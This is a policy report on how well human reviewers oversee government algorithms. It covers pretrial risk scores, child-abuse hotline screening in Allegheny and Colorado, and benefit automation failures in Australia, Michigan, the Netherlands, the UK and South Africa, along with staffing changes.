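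The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), supports the view that the PSA was weak. Commissioners did move modestly towards the PSA's recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when the commissioner did not. But across the whole trial, 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the commissioner had the PSA and 27% when the commissioner did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change either.

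Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that people with very different PSA scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so commissioners could learn little from the score. The second is their estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that's right, even a perfect score and a perfect reviewer could hardly have reduced crime or missed court dates through bail, though they could still have spared people from paying bail or staying in jail for no reason.

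Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would produce the scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The final report came four years later, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use. A county can therefore do much of the testing that Green recommends without making its use of the tool depend on the results.

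### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is the main exception to Green's evidence that officials override software badly. Workers on its hotline take reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records from welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. The tool turns these predictions into scores from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", although a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

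A technical fault then created a natural test. For some families, the database wrongly returned zeros for facts such as past contact with services, so workers saw the wrong score, though most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 to calculate the correct scores and compare them with workers' decisions.

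Workers often made up for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the true score was higher, they investigated almost 60% of reports, compared with about 30% of other reports showing scores in that range. They investigated children who should have had a "mandatory" label at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

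Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly labelled "mandatory", only slightly less than the 66% they investigated among all reports with that label. For lower scores, overestimates made little difference to what they did.

The tool probably did influence the workers, so its errors could have misled them. Among reports that should have had the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. A serious limitation is that De-Arteaga and colleagues could only check whether workers corrected the fault, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. They have some evidence on that too. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores of 11 to 15 were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated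 in that range. This comparison leaves out every family the workers decided not to investigate, which is the selective-labels problem again.

Workers also reduced the tool's racial disparities. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was nine points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes the irony that the county had introduced the tool partly to reduce workers' own biases.

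Cheng compared the hotline with a fully automated version that never existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the hotline before and after it adopted the tool, and found that racial disparities had hardly changed. Both findings can be true if workers prevented the algorithm from widening an existing gap. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions were better, because children's actual risk may differ between groups.

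Judges' overrides of risk scores in Kentucky bail decisions widened the racial gap in detention, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### A field experiment in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence that officials and an algorithm can work well together. It reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care.

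Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. Hospital records help avoid the selective-labels problem because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated the family.

When the teams had the score, they investigated different families, but not more families overall or more with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer harm-related hospital visits later, though this result was less certain.

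Grimon and Mills think the score helped mainly by summarising a family's long history, which left the team free to think about the new allegation. The teams' notes support this, because teams with the score more often mentioned custody, other children in the home, and whether something had changed. If the county had judged the tool by how often its teams agreed with the score, it would have missed this benefit.

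Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with the score did at least as well. The difference was not statistically significant, so the paper's claim that people and algorithm together "outperformed either party on its own" is a bit strong for children's health. The evidence on disparities is clearer. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it.

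The trial has other weaknesses. The overall health result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and hospital visits are an indirect measure of abuse. Grimon and Mills also excluded 544 children whose cases went to an overflow team that never opened the tool, after finding that they distorted one of the results. Excluding them was reasonable, but it could affect the findings. Another trial would be valuable. Grimon and Mills describe a trial of a similar tool at a different agency, but COVID disrupted it too much for it to detect effects on children.

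### Tools that officials almost never override

Most agencies never run a trial, and the only figure available is often how frequently staff depart from the software. Three European examples, all from before 2025, have very low rates:

| System | What the software does | How often officials changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Poland's job centres | Sorts unemployed people into three profiles that determine what help they can get | 0.58% |
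| VioGén, Spanish police | Rates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer another attack | About 5% |
| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | Rates prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending | 3.2% |

The Polish figure comes from government data that the digital-rights group Panoptykon obtained. Clerks could change a profile, but critics thought they rarely did because they lacked time, feared their supervisors' reaction or assumed the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019. The Spanish figure comes from a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation. Spain has since introduced a new version of VioGén.

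Some of these officials were probably rubber-stamping the results, but an override rate alone can't establish that, because it counts both the errors that reviewers correct and the correct results that they make wrong. Two imaginary agencies, each with 10,000 decisions and the same 3.2% override rate as RisCanvi, show how different the situations behind that rate can be.

| | Accurate tool, careful reviewers | Poor tool, passive reviewers |
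|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 300 | 2,000 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 270 | 200 |
| Correct results that reviewers spoil | 50 | 120 |
| Total overrides | 320 | 320 |
| Errors after review | 80 | 1,920 |

The second agency is left with 24 times as many errors as the first. The difference is in the results that reviewers accepted, so someone has to check a sample of those to tell the agencies apart.

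A system's rules also affect the override rate. Spanish police could raise VioGén's risk rating but not lower it, so the 5% excludes cases in which an officer thought the rating was too high. Officers also answered the questions VioGén used to calculate the rating. An officer who disagreed could have changed an answer instead of overriding the result, and the case would have appeared in the statistics as agreement. Moon and colleagues cite research in which child welfare workers manipulated a tool's inputs in this way.

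Outcomes don't easily settle the matter either. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Even a useful tool would miss some killings, because most women in the system had low ratings. High ratings are even harder to check because they bring police protection. If nobody attacks a woman with a high rating, the software may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

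A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. The Dane County judge disagreed with about a quarter of the recommendations after seeing them, a far higher share than officials in Poland, Spain or Catalonia did. The tool still brought no measurable benefit.

### What the better cases had in common

The clearest difference is whether officials had information the software lacked. Workers in Allegheny County heard the call and could look up the records, so a faulty score was only one piece of evidence. In Colorado the score excluded the current allegation by design, and the workers knew this, so they could treat it as a summary of the past and use their own judgement about what had just happened. The best judges in Angelova's study also seemed to use information that the algorithm lacked.

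But extra information isn't enough for review to improve outcomes. The tool also has to be informative, and the decision has to affect the outcome. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the Dane County judge had information beyond the PSA and its inputs, but the score added little and the decision itself may have had little effect on crime.

More time probably helps, though the evidence is less direct. In Colorado, nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the team talked for at least 15 minutes. Difficult cases take longer to discuss, so this doesn't prove that more discussion would improve other decisions. But a 15-minute discussion among five people uses 75 minutes of staff time, and the three minutes a reviewer gets in the benefits agency example are too short for one.

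The county kept its full teams and added a score, so the trial is evidence for giving existing staff decision support, but it doesn't show that fewer reviewers could get the same results. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that preventing maltreatment would save more than that, but the county didn't save money by replacing social workers.

Feedback is the condition with the weakest evidence, mainly because officials rarely receive it. Judges hear when a defendant they released commits a crime, but they never find out that one they detained would not have, which may push them towards detention. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* reports that workers in Allegheny County knew so little about how their tool worked that they made a game of guessing what affected the score. None of the studies gave officials regular reports on which of their overrides had been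 right, so nobody knows how much that would help.

Agencies could start by recording what happens after an override. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, advised the county to clarify its procedures for overriding the PSA, monitor their effects, and limit its use of the score for missed court dates. A benefits agency could go further and investigate a small random sample of the claims its fraud model passes, but a court can't ethically release dangerous people at random to learn whether it should have detained them.

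Experience may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and question whether people who started later would catch its errors as well. Child protection agencies have high staff turnover, so within a few years most of the people checking such a tool may never have done the job without it.

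## What happened when agencies cut back human checks

Hotline workers in Allegheny County made up for many faulty scores because they could hear the call and look up the family's records. Benefit agencies in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and the UK cut back such checks as they automated. They removed the staff who did the checks, replaced them with less experienced staff, or gave them too little information. All four agencies used fixed rules, data matching or risk scores, and none used a language model.

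### Australia's income averaging

Australians on benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and those earnings determine their payment for that fortnight. The tax office has totals for longer periods, usually a year. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer used to contact the person or the employer to work out why. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year. The Royal Commission that later investigated, in a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, thought those reviews had probably found most of the overpayments, and that a discrepancy didn't necessarily mean anyone had been overpaid.

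The programme that replaced this work, nicknamed Robodebt, ran under several names from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. In its automated form, it prompted people to explain a discrepancy online. If they didn't, it divided their annual income evenly between fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights with no income. Averaging their income over the year makes it A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and issues a demand for A$5,850, even though the person owes nothing.

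ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reported that the government wanted to raise as many debts in a week as the department had usually raised in a year. It succeeded, and by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The people accused of owing money had to find the payslips, which compliance officers had previously done, and APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

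Numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People who won their appeals had their own debts corrected, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions, and that the agency bring cases with significant legal problems to senior officials. It also wanted managers to consult frontline staff and respond to their feedback. Ministers had dismissed or ignored warnings from public servants, among others, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

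In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful soon afterwards. By then the scheme had claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, which cites the Royal Commission, puts the expected savings at A$1.5 billion and the net cost at A$565 million. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the cost at over A$2.4 billion after several class actions. The difference probably comes partly from later compensation and partly from different ways of counting refunded debts.

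Robodebt compensation is still being paid. An earlier settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS reported that about 125,000 people will share the new settlement, an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the law firm Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

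### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. If someone didn't reply in time, or gave an answer the software treated as suspicious, it could issue a fraud finding without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and it could take what was owed from wages and tax refunds.

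MiDAS also made a mistake similar to Robodebt's. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked for only part of the quarter seemed to have hidden income in the weeks they claimed benefits.

The agency cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its staff, around the time it introduced the system. Falling unemployment would probably have allowed some of these cuts anyway, but the cuts left fewer people to answer claimants or notice that fraud findings had surged.

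Legal-aid lawyers noticed the problem because they suddenly had many more clients accused of fraud. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a federal lawsuit led to a 2017 settlement that required it to review old cases. The agency found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the software had made alone were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong.

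The 41-point gap is some of the best available evidence that human involvement reduced errors in a real agency. But it isn't a fair test, because the agency didn't assign cases at random, and the cases staff saw may have been different. An error rate of 44% is also far too high for accusations of fraud. Staff can easily agree with the software when they start from its accusation and perhaps an unanswered questionnaire.

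Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the agency for violating their constitutional rights. In 2024, after some people had gone bankrupt, a court gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement.

### Dutch reviewers who didn't know why families were flagged

The Dutch tax authority kept human reviewers when it began using a risk model in 2013 to score applications for childcare allowance. Officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand, but according to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, they received no information about why the model had scored a family highly.

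This left the reviewers without what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. An official with no particular fact to check has to search the whole file for something wrong, and a file full of contracts and receipts is often missing a signature. The reviewers also couldn't see that a non-Dutch nationality could raise the score, a practice the Dutch data protection authority later ruled unlawful and discriminatory.

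The tax authority did even more damage after a reviewer found a problem, because it interpreted the law as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 in a year but couldn't prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share could have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Under it, a reviewer who had unlimited time and fully understood the risk model would still have sent out ruinous demands.

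Parents and their lawyers complained for years. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 parents who used one childminding agency, and an internal legal adviser recommended compensating them, but managers didn't follow the advice. Journalists and two members of parliament kept investigating. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021.

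The Dutch state promised victims at least €30,000 each. Around 69,000 people had applied by early 2025, and the state had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims, so the minimum payments alone come to about €1.2 billion. It also had to create a separate organisation to reconstruct each family's history, often from incomplete files, and decide who had suffered additional losses.

### The British child benefit checks

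The British case is smaller and much better documented, and it comes closest to showing how much a single human check mattered. About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad can keep receiving the money for years.

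To find these families, HMRC gave claimants' details to the Home Office, which searched airline records for the same people and reported those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The check used data matching rather than a machine-learning model trained on past fraud, and it gave no estimate of how likely each match was to be right.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error in Child Benefit payments* (2026) explains why matches were often wrong. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the records included people who never boarded. The records also left out ferry and train journeys, so someone who flew to France and came home through the Channel Tunnel appeared not to have returned. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data couldn't establish where someone lived.

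HMRC took this warning seriously in a 2024 pilot. Experienced compliance staff checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for evidence that each person was still working in Britain. This took some judgement, because a payment recorded there might be a pension or come from an international employer. Of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated, staff removed 527 before anyone contacted the family. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove where they lived. It concluded that 2,245 were ineligible.

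For the full rollout, HMRC planned to use staff with compliance experience from tax credits, a benefit that was closing. These staff weren't available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, policy and analytical staff decided that the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process, after a family had lost its payments. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

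A minister gave a different reason that November, telling MPs that HMRC had excluded the check "to streamline the process". The same answer (UK Parliament, 2025) mentions funding for 180 more counter-fraud staff. HMRC therefore had money to hire staff but too few who could do this job.

Two other changes complicate any comparison with the pilot. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only after the rollout began. HMRC also sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, a version it had never tested. HMRC believes most of the families received this letter.

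#### How the problem came to light

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025 and suspended payments at the start of each one. It told the auditors that it didn't use automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension manually. That may be correct, but without the payroll check, staff had little basis for rejecting a match. The software's matches effectively determined whose payments were suspended, except for a few groups that HMRC removed first, such as civil servants posted abroad.

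The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, an investigation with the Guardian, reports that one family whose child benefit was suspended had never flown, because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others had returned to Northern Ireland through Dublin and across the land border, so the Home Office had no record of their return. A benefits adviser contacted HMRC in October because journalists had started asking about the suspensions.

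HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October as calls increased. It handled 132 calls from affected claimants in the week of 15 September and 2,798 in the week of 20 October. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole didn't rise, so managers who watched only complaints would have missed the problem.

HMRC was opening enquiries faster than it could learn from the replies. Families had a month to answer the first letter, but HMRC increased new enquiries from under 300 a week in early September to 5,240 in the week of 20 October. It opened about 40% of all enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October, just as it was realising that something was wrong. A slower start would have limited the damage even if HMRC had still made all its other mistakes.

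#### What the missing check was worth

At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries and trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check. By mid-November it had used this check to restore payments to 5,327 families. The temporary staff learned a usable version of the check within weeks, although HMRC had assumed in May that its only options were an expert check or no early check.

HMRC also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply, and let them confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. It handled over 22,500 calls between August and February. If each call took 15 minutes, that is about 5,600 hours. Checking payroll records for all 23,794 matches would have taken about 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. Both times are guesses, and HMRC would have received many calls anyway, but leaving out the check is unlikely to have saved much labour.

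The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the rollout as of April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 13%, before suspension | 22%, after suspension |
| Not yet decided | 0% | 3% |

Moving the check can't directly explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because the auditors counted everyone cleared through payroll records in both columns, whenever the check took place. HMRC thinks the fall came from letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, which required less proof. The simplified payroll check was also more generous than the original. The longer travel period may have added people who had gone abroad years earlier and since returned.

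HMRC wrongly suspended payments to 14,156 families. It cleared 5,327 of them (38%) through payroll records, and those families would have kept their payments if staff had looked at the records first. HMRC would still have suspended payments to most of the other 8,829, because the payroll system doesn't show that a self-employed or unemployed parent lives in Britain. In the pilot, too, 39% of the families who lost their payments turned out to be eligible. The payroll check was valuable, but giving families a chance to reply before suspending their payments would have been better still.

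A finding of ineligibility isn't always proof that someone left the country, either. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported in January that 5,600 cases were still open because the families hadn't responded, and that HMRC deemed them to have left. Most of them probably had emigrated, but some may have missed the letter or given up on the questions. The Detail reports that appeals overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility.

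HMRC's figures changed a lot as the cases closed. It had predicted in an internal document that 64% of the suspensions would prove correct. In January it told MPs that at least 71% were wrong, and in March it revised that to about 60%. In the latest count, which HMRC's chief executive sent to the Treasury Committee on 2 September, about 14,400 families were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible.

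Compensation has been far smaller than the Australian and Dutch payments. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 people, though it also backdated the benefits it restored. Unlike Robodebt, the exercise still saved money. HMRC puts the gross savings at £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had expected in the first year.

#### A slower restart

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week and increased this to 100 from the second half of April. Staff now check payroll records first, and a family has at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. The travel data include ferries and trains, and HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. During the restart, a separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned families to ask whether they understood the letters.

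This is a lot of human oversight for a small number of cases, and HMRC didn't keep it at that level for long. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so it had gone well beyond 100 a week, and it has since moved the exercise into normal operation. Of the roughly 650 cases it had closed, almost half were ineligible. That rate could rise, because eligible families' cases closed soonest in the first rollout, and only 8% of the cases closed by the end of that December were ineligible.

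Marks expects savings to fall short of the £350 million that the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel. It has promised safeguards this time, such as ignoring absences from before a family's claim began.

### A court challenge in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with almost no income. People apply online, and software checks their bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the system could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for a relative. An official could have asked the applicant where the money came from, but under the rules the software's answer was often final, and applicants could appeal only online.

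The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. The government changed the rules in the same period, so the fall doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026.

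### Which faults a reviewer could have caught

These agencies made two kinds of mistake. Some got a fact wrong about a particular person, which an official with access to the right records could have corrected. Others applied a bad rule to everyone, and an official following instructions would have applied it too.

| Fault | What someone reviewing one case could do | What it took to fix it for everyone |
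|---|---|---|
| A parent flagged as abroad was on a British payroll (UK) | Look it up and drop the case | An early payroll check |
| A family never boarded its flight (UK) | Ask them before suspending payment | A chance to reply first |
| Return journeys through Dublin were missing (UK) | Clear the family if they explained | A change to which matches HMRC pursued |
| A claimant never saw the questionnaire (Michigan) | Phone or write to them | An end to automatic findings |
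| Average income counted as proof of a debt (Australia) | Get payslips, if the agency allowed time for it | A legal challenge and a change of policy |
| Nationality raised the risk score (Netherlands) | Very little, without seeing the reasons for the score | An investigation of the model |
| A small error cost a year's allowance (Netherlands) | Nothing, if they followed the rule | New court rulings and legislation |

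Robodebt falls between the two kinds. The old compliance officers would have avoided many false debts by finding out when people had worked, so removing them did harm. But adding a reviewer at the end of the process wouldn't have helped if that person's job was to confirm that the computer had divided the annual income correctly, because the arithmetic was right but didn't prove that anyone owed money.

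This supports Green's case for making agencies justify a system before they use it. A lawyer who examined averaging properly in 2015 could have prevented hundreds of thousands of false debts, while each reviewer could have stopped only the ones they saw. But the British payroll check supports the other side, because approval before launch protects people only if it covers the system the agency is going to run. HMRC had run a pilot and documented the weaknesses of its data before it decided to drop a safeguard. It thought its internal process was outside the remit of the cross-government board, so it didn't tell the board about the decision, and the board approved the rollout two months later.

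The agencies also repeatedly treated a failure to respond as evidence. Australians who didn't respond got a debt calculated from their averaged income, people in Michigan got a fraud finding, and British families lost their benefit. Software lets an agency send thousands of accusations with little staff work, and counting silence against people lets it close those cases with little more. Claimants have to do the investigating instead, unpaid, by searching for old payslips and boarding passes. The formula for oversight hours leaves this work out because it counts only staff time.

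### Who does the repair work

Fixing these failures created oversight work, much of it outside the agencies that had cut their checks. Lawyers, tribunals, advice groups and journalists found many of the errors, and auditors and inquiries explained them. In Australia, a law firm is now assessing the compensation claims.

The settlement allows up to A$60 million for running that process. If all of it went to assessors at A$120 an hour, it would pay for 500,000 hours of work, as many as the 312 caseworkers in the earlier example worked in a year. The actual number will be lower because the money also has to cover computers and postage, but deciding how much to pay people for debts they never owed will still take a lot of skilled work.

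Correcting wrong decisions rarely restores the jobs that were cut. Michigan reviewed 62,784 fraud findings after cutting about 400 staff. At half an hour each, the reviews would have taken about 20 people one year. Even at four hours each, they would have taken 157 people one year, and then the work would have ended. The Dutch effort has lasted much longer because officials have to establish what happened to each family over many years, as well as whether a decision was wrong.

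Correcting an agency's mistakes may also take different people from the ones it let go. HMRC could train temporary staff to recognise a British salary, but deciding whether a false debt led to someone's eviction takes legal and social-work skills. An agency that expects to bring back former caseworkers may find that they are no longer available and that the job has changed.

### What a sample of scandals can show

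These cases are well documented because they went badly wrong. Governments don't hold royal commissions when an agency drops a pointless check and saves money, so the cases don't show how often cutting human checks causes harm. A list of scandals also leaves out agencies that make many small errors without anyone noticing.

Even the British comparison, the best of them, mixes the effects of a later payroll check, a longer travel period, a more difficult letter and less experienced staff. HMRC could easily have isolated the effect of the later payroll check by checking payroll records first for a random half of its matches. If 22% of matched families were on a British payroll, as in the rollout, the first 1,000 matches would have included about 110 such families in each half. Within weeks, HMRC would have known that it was about to suspend payments to thousands of people whose salaries were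 in its own records.

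## Whether government staffing has moved toward oversight

Michigan cut about 400 jobs around the time it automated its fraud findings, while HMRC was short of experienced staff to check its travel data. Two conflicting cases can't establish a trend, and there is little good data on other agencies. The most detailed staffing figures come from a Swedish town and a British department. The Swedish figures contradict one another. The British figures are reliable, but they describe a large team of reviewers that the government hired mainly because of fraud, not automation.

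### What would count as a shift

If an agency's 100 caseworkers go from spending 10% of their time checking software's output to spending 30%, the agency does three times as much oversight without hiring or dismissing anyone. Oversight can also grow while most caseworkers lose their jobs, as in the earlier benefits agency example. Staffing has shifted toward oversight in both cases, because automation has led people to spend more hours on it.

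Occupation statistics would not show the change in the first case and would show only the job losses in the second, because they have no category for overseers. A caseworker who now checks drafts all day is still counted as a caseworker. *AI and the Future of Work*, from a task force that the American non-profit SCSP runs with the chipmaker Nvidia, finds that AI changes particular tasks first, often without immediately changing job titles or employment levels.

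Researchers therefore have to use another occupation as a stand-in for people who oversee software. *From Automation-Induced Job Loss to a Supervisory Economy?* (2026), which covers 12 economies from 2014 to 2023, uses the share of senior and middle managers. It finds that this share had no significant effect on unemployment and didn't significantly change AI's effect on it. But most managers supervise people. The head of a welfare office would count as an overseer in this data, while a caseworker who checks 100 fraud flags a week would not, so the result is weak evidence about oversight of software.

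The same paper says that vacancies for people who supervise or audit AI have grown steadily in Australia, Germany and the United States, with titles such as "algorithmic-risk manager". It cites no source for this claim, and two of its four peer reviewers did not approve the paper. Even good data on job advertisements would miss caseworkers whose tasks had changed, and would count compliance jobs that employers had merely renamed.

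### Trelleborg's caseworkers

Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 40,000 people, began automating decisions on social assistance in 2017. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* describes the system in early 2020. First-time applicants met a caseworker and then had to reapply online every month. Fixed-rule software compared each new application with the previous month's and with records from seven agencies. If little had changed, the software made the decision; otherwise, it passed the application to a caseworker.

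The Eticas Foundation, citing a 2019 AlgorithmWatch publication, writes that the town cut its caseworkers from 11 to three. That is hard to reconcile with the software handling only about a third of reapplications and no first applications. Even if the caseworkers had previously spent all their time on reapplications, and the automated ones had each taken as long as the others, the software could have replaced fewer than four of the 11. UiPath, the supplier, writes in its case study *RPA in the Public Sector* that the system freed two employees for other work.

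The town also changed its welfare policy, which could partly explain any larger fall. In slides from 2018, Schlyter, who presented the model for the municipality, contrasts an approach based on the right to support with one that puts work first. Eticas adds that the number of people receiving assistance fell substantially, which would reduce the need for caseworkers whatever software the office used.

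Trelleborg said it was moving staff from handling documents to meeting people, and the OECD's page on the project also mentions more time for work with individual citizens. If that happened, the town doesn't fit either side of the economists' argument very well, because its caseworkers didn't become overseers and didn't necessarily lose their jobs.

The town doesn't seem to have used much of the time it saved to check the software. A journalist had to go to court to get the source code, which had apparently contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people since 2017. The chief economist of a professional union spent over a year trying to find out how the system reached its decisions. Both were doing oversight work, but it would not appear in the town's staffing figures.

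Simple comparisons of staff numbers can be misleading, as a second Swedish town shows. When Kungsbacka introduced the "Trelleborg model" in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers resigned in protest, and most never came back. They doubted that automated decisions were legal and thought the reorganisation would make them miss problems such as risks to a child's welfare. Kungsbacka had still not fully automated its decisions in early 2020. Someone comparing its staff in 2017 and 2019 might have concluded that software had replaced these workers, although they resigned before it made any decisions.

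### Britain's 5,930 benefit reviewers

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) created Targeted Case Reviews in 2022 to deal with the fraud and error that had built up in Universal Credit during the pandemic. An agent asks a claimant for evidence, reads it, interviews the claimant by phone and has any wrong payment corrected. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the programme started with seven agents at one site. The review numbers below come from DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

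| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents around the end of the year | Nearly 900 | 3,100 | About 5,930 |
| Reviews completed | 24,180 | 202,130 | 923,630 |
| Share of reviewed claims that were incorrect | 32% | 24% | 20% |

These reviews are thorough. The average agent completed 1.07 a day in 2024–25, while someone doing the three-minute checks in the earlier staffing example would complete about 160.

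The last staffing figure includes employees of TP, an outsourcing company. DWP had concluded that it couldn't recruit enough reviewers while also hiring work coaches, and it didn't expect to have enough office space for them. By January 2025, TP had about 2,600 full-time-equivalent agents on the reviews. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024 25* (2025) puts the department's own workforce at nearly 89,000. Civil service numbers therefore exclude more than two fifths of the reviewers.

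Whether this counts as a shift toward oversight depends partly on what the agents check. Universal Credit is already heavily automated. Employers report wages to HMRC every month, and the benefit adjusts to match. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), Neil Couling, the DWP director general who designed the benefit, told MPs that the department could not have run it without automatic adjustments because it expected about two million claimants to be in work. Peter Schofield, the department's top official, said overpayments from this kind of income are now close to zero. Automation left reviewers with very little to do where the data were good enough to determine the adjustment.

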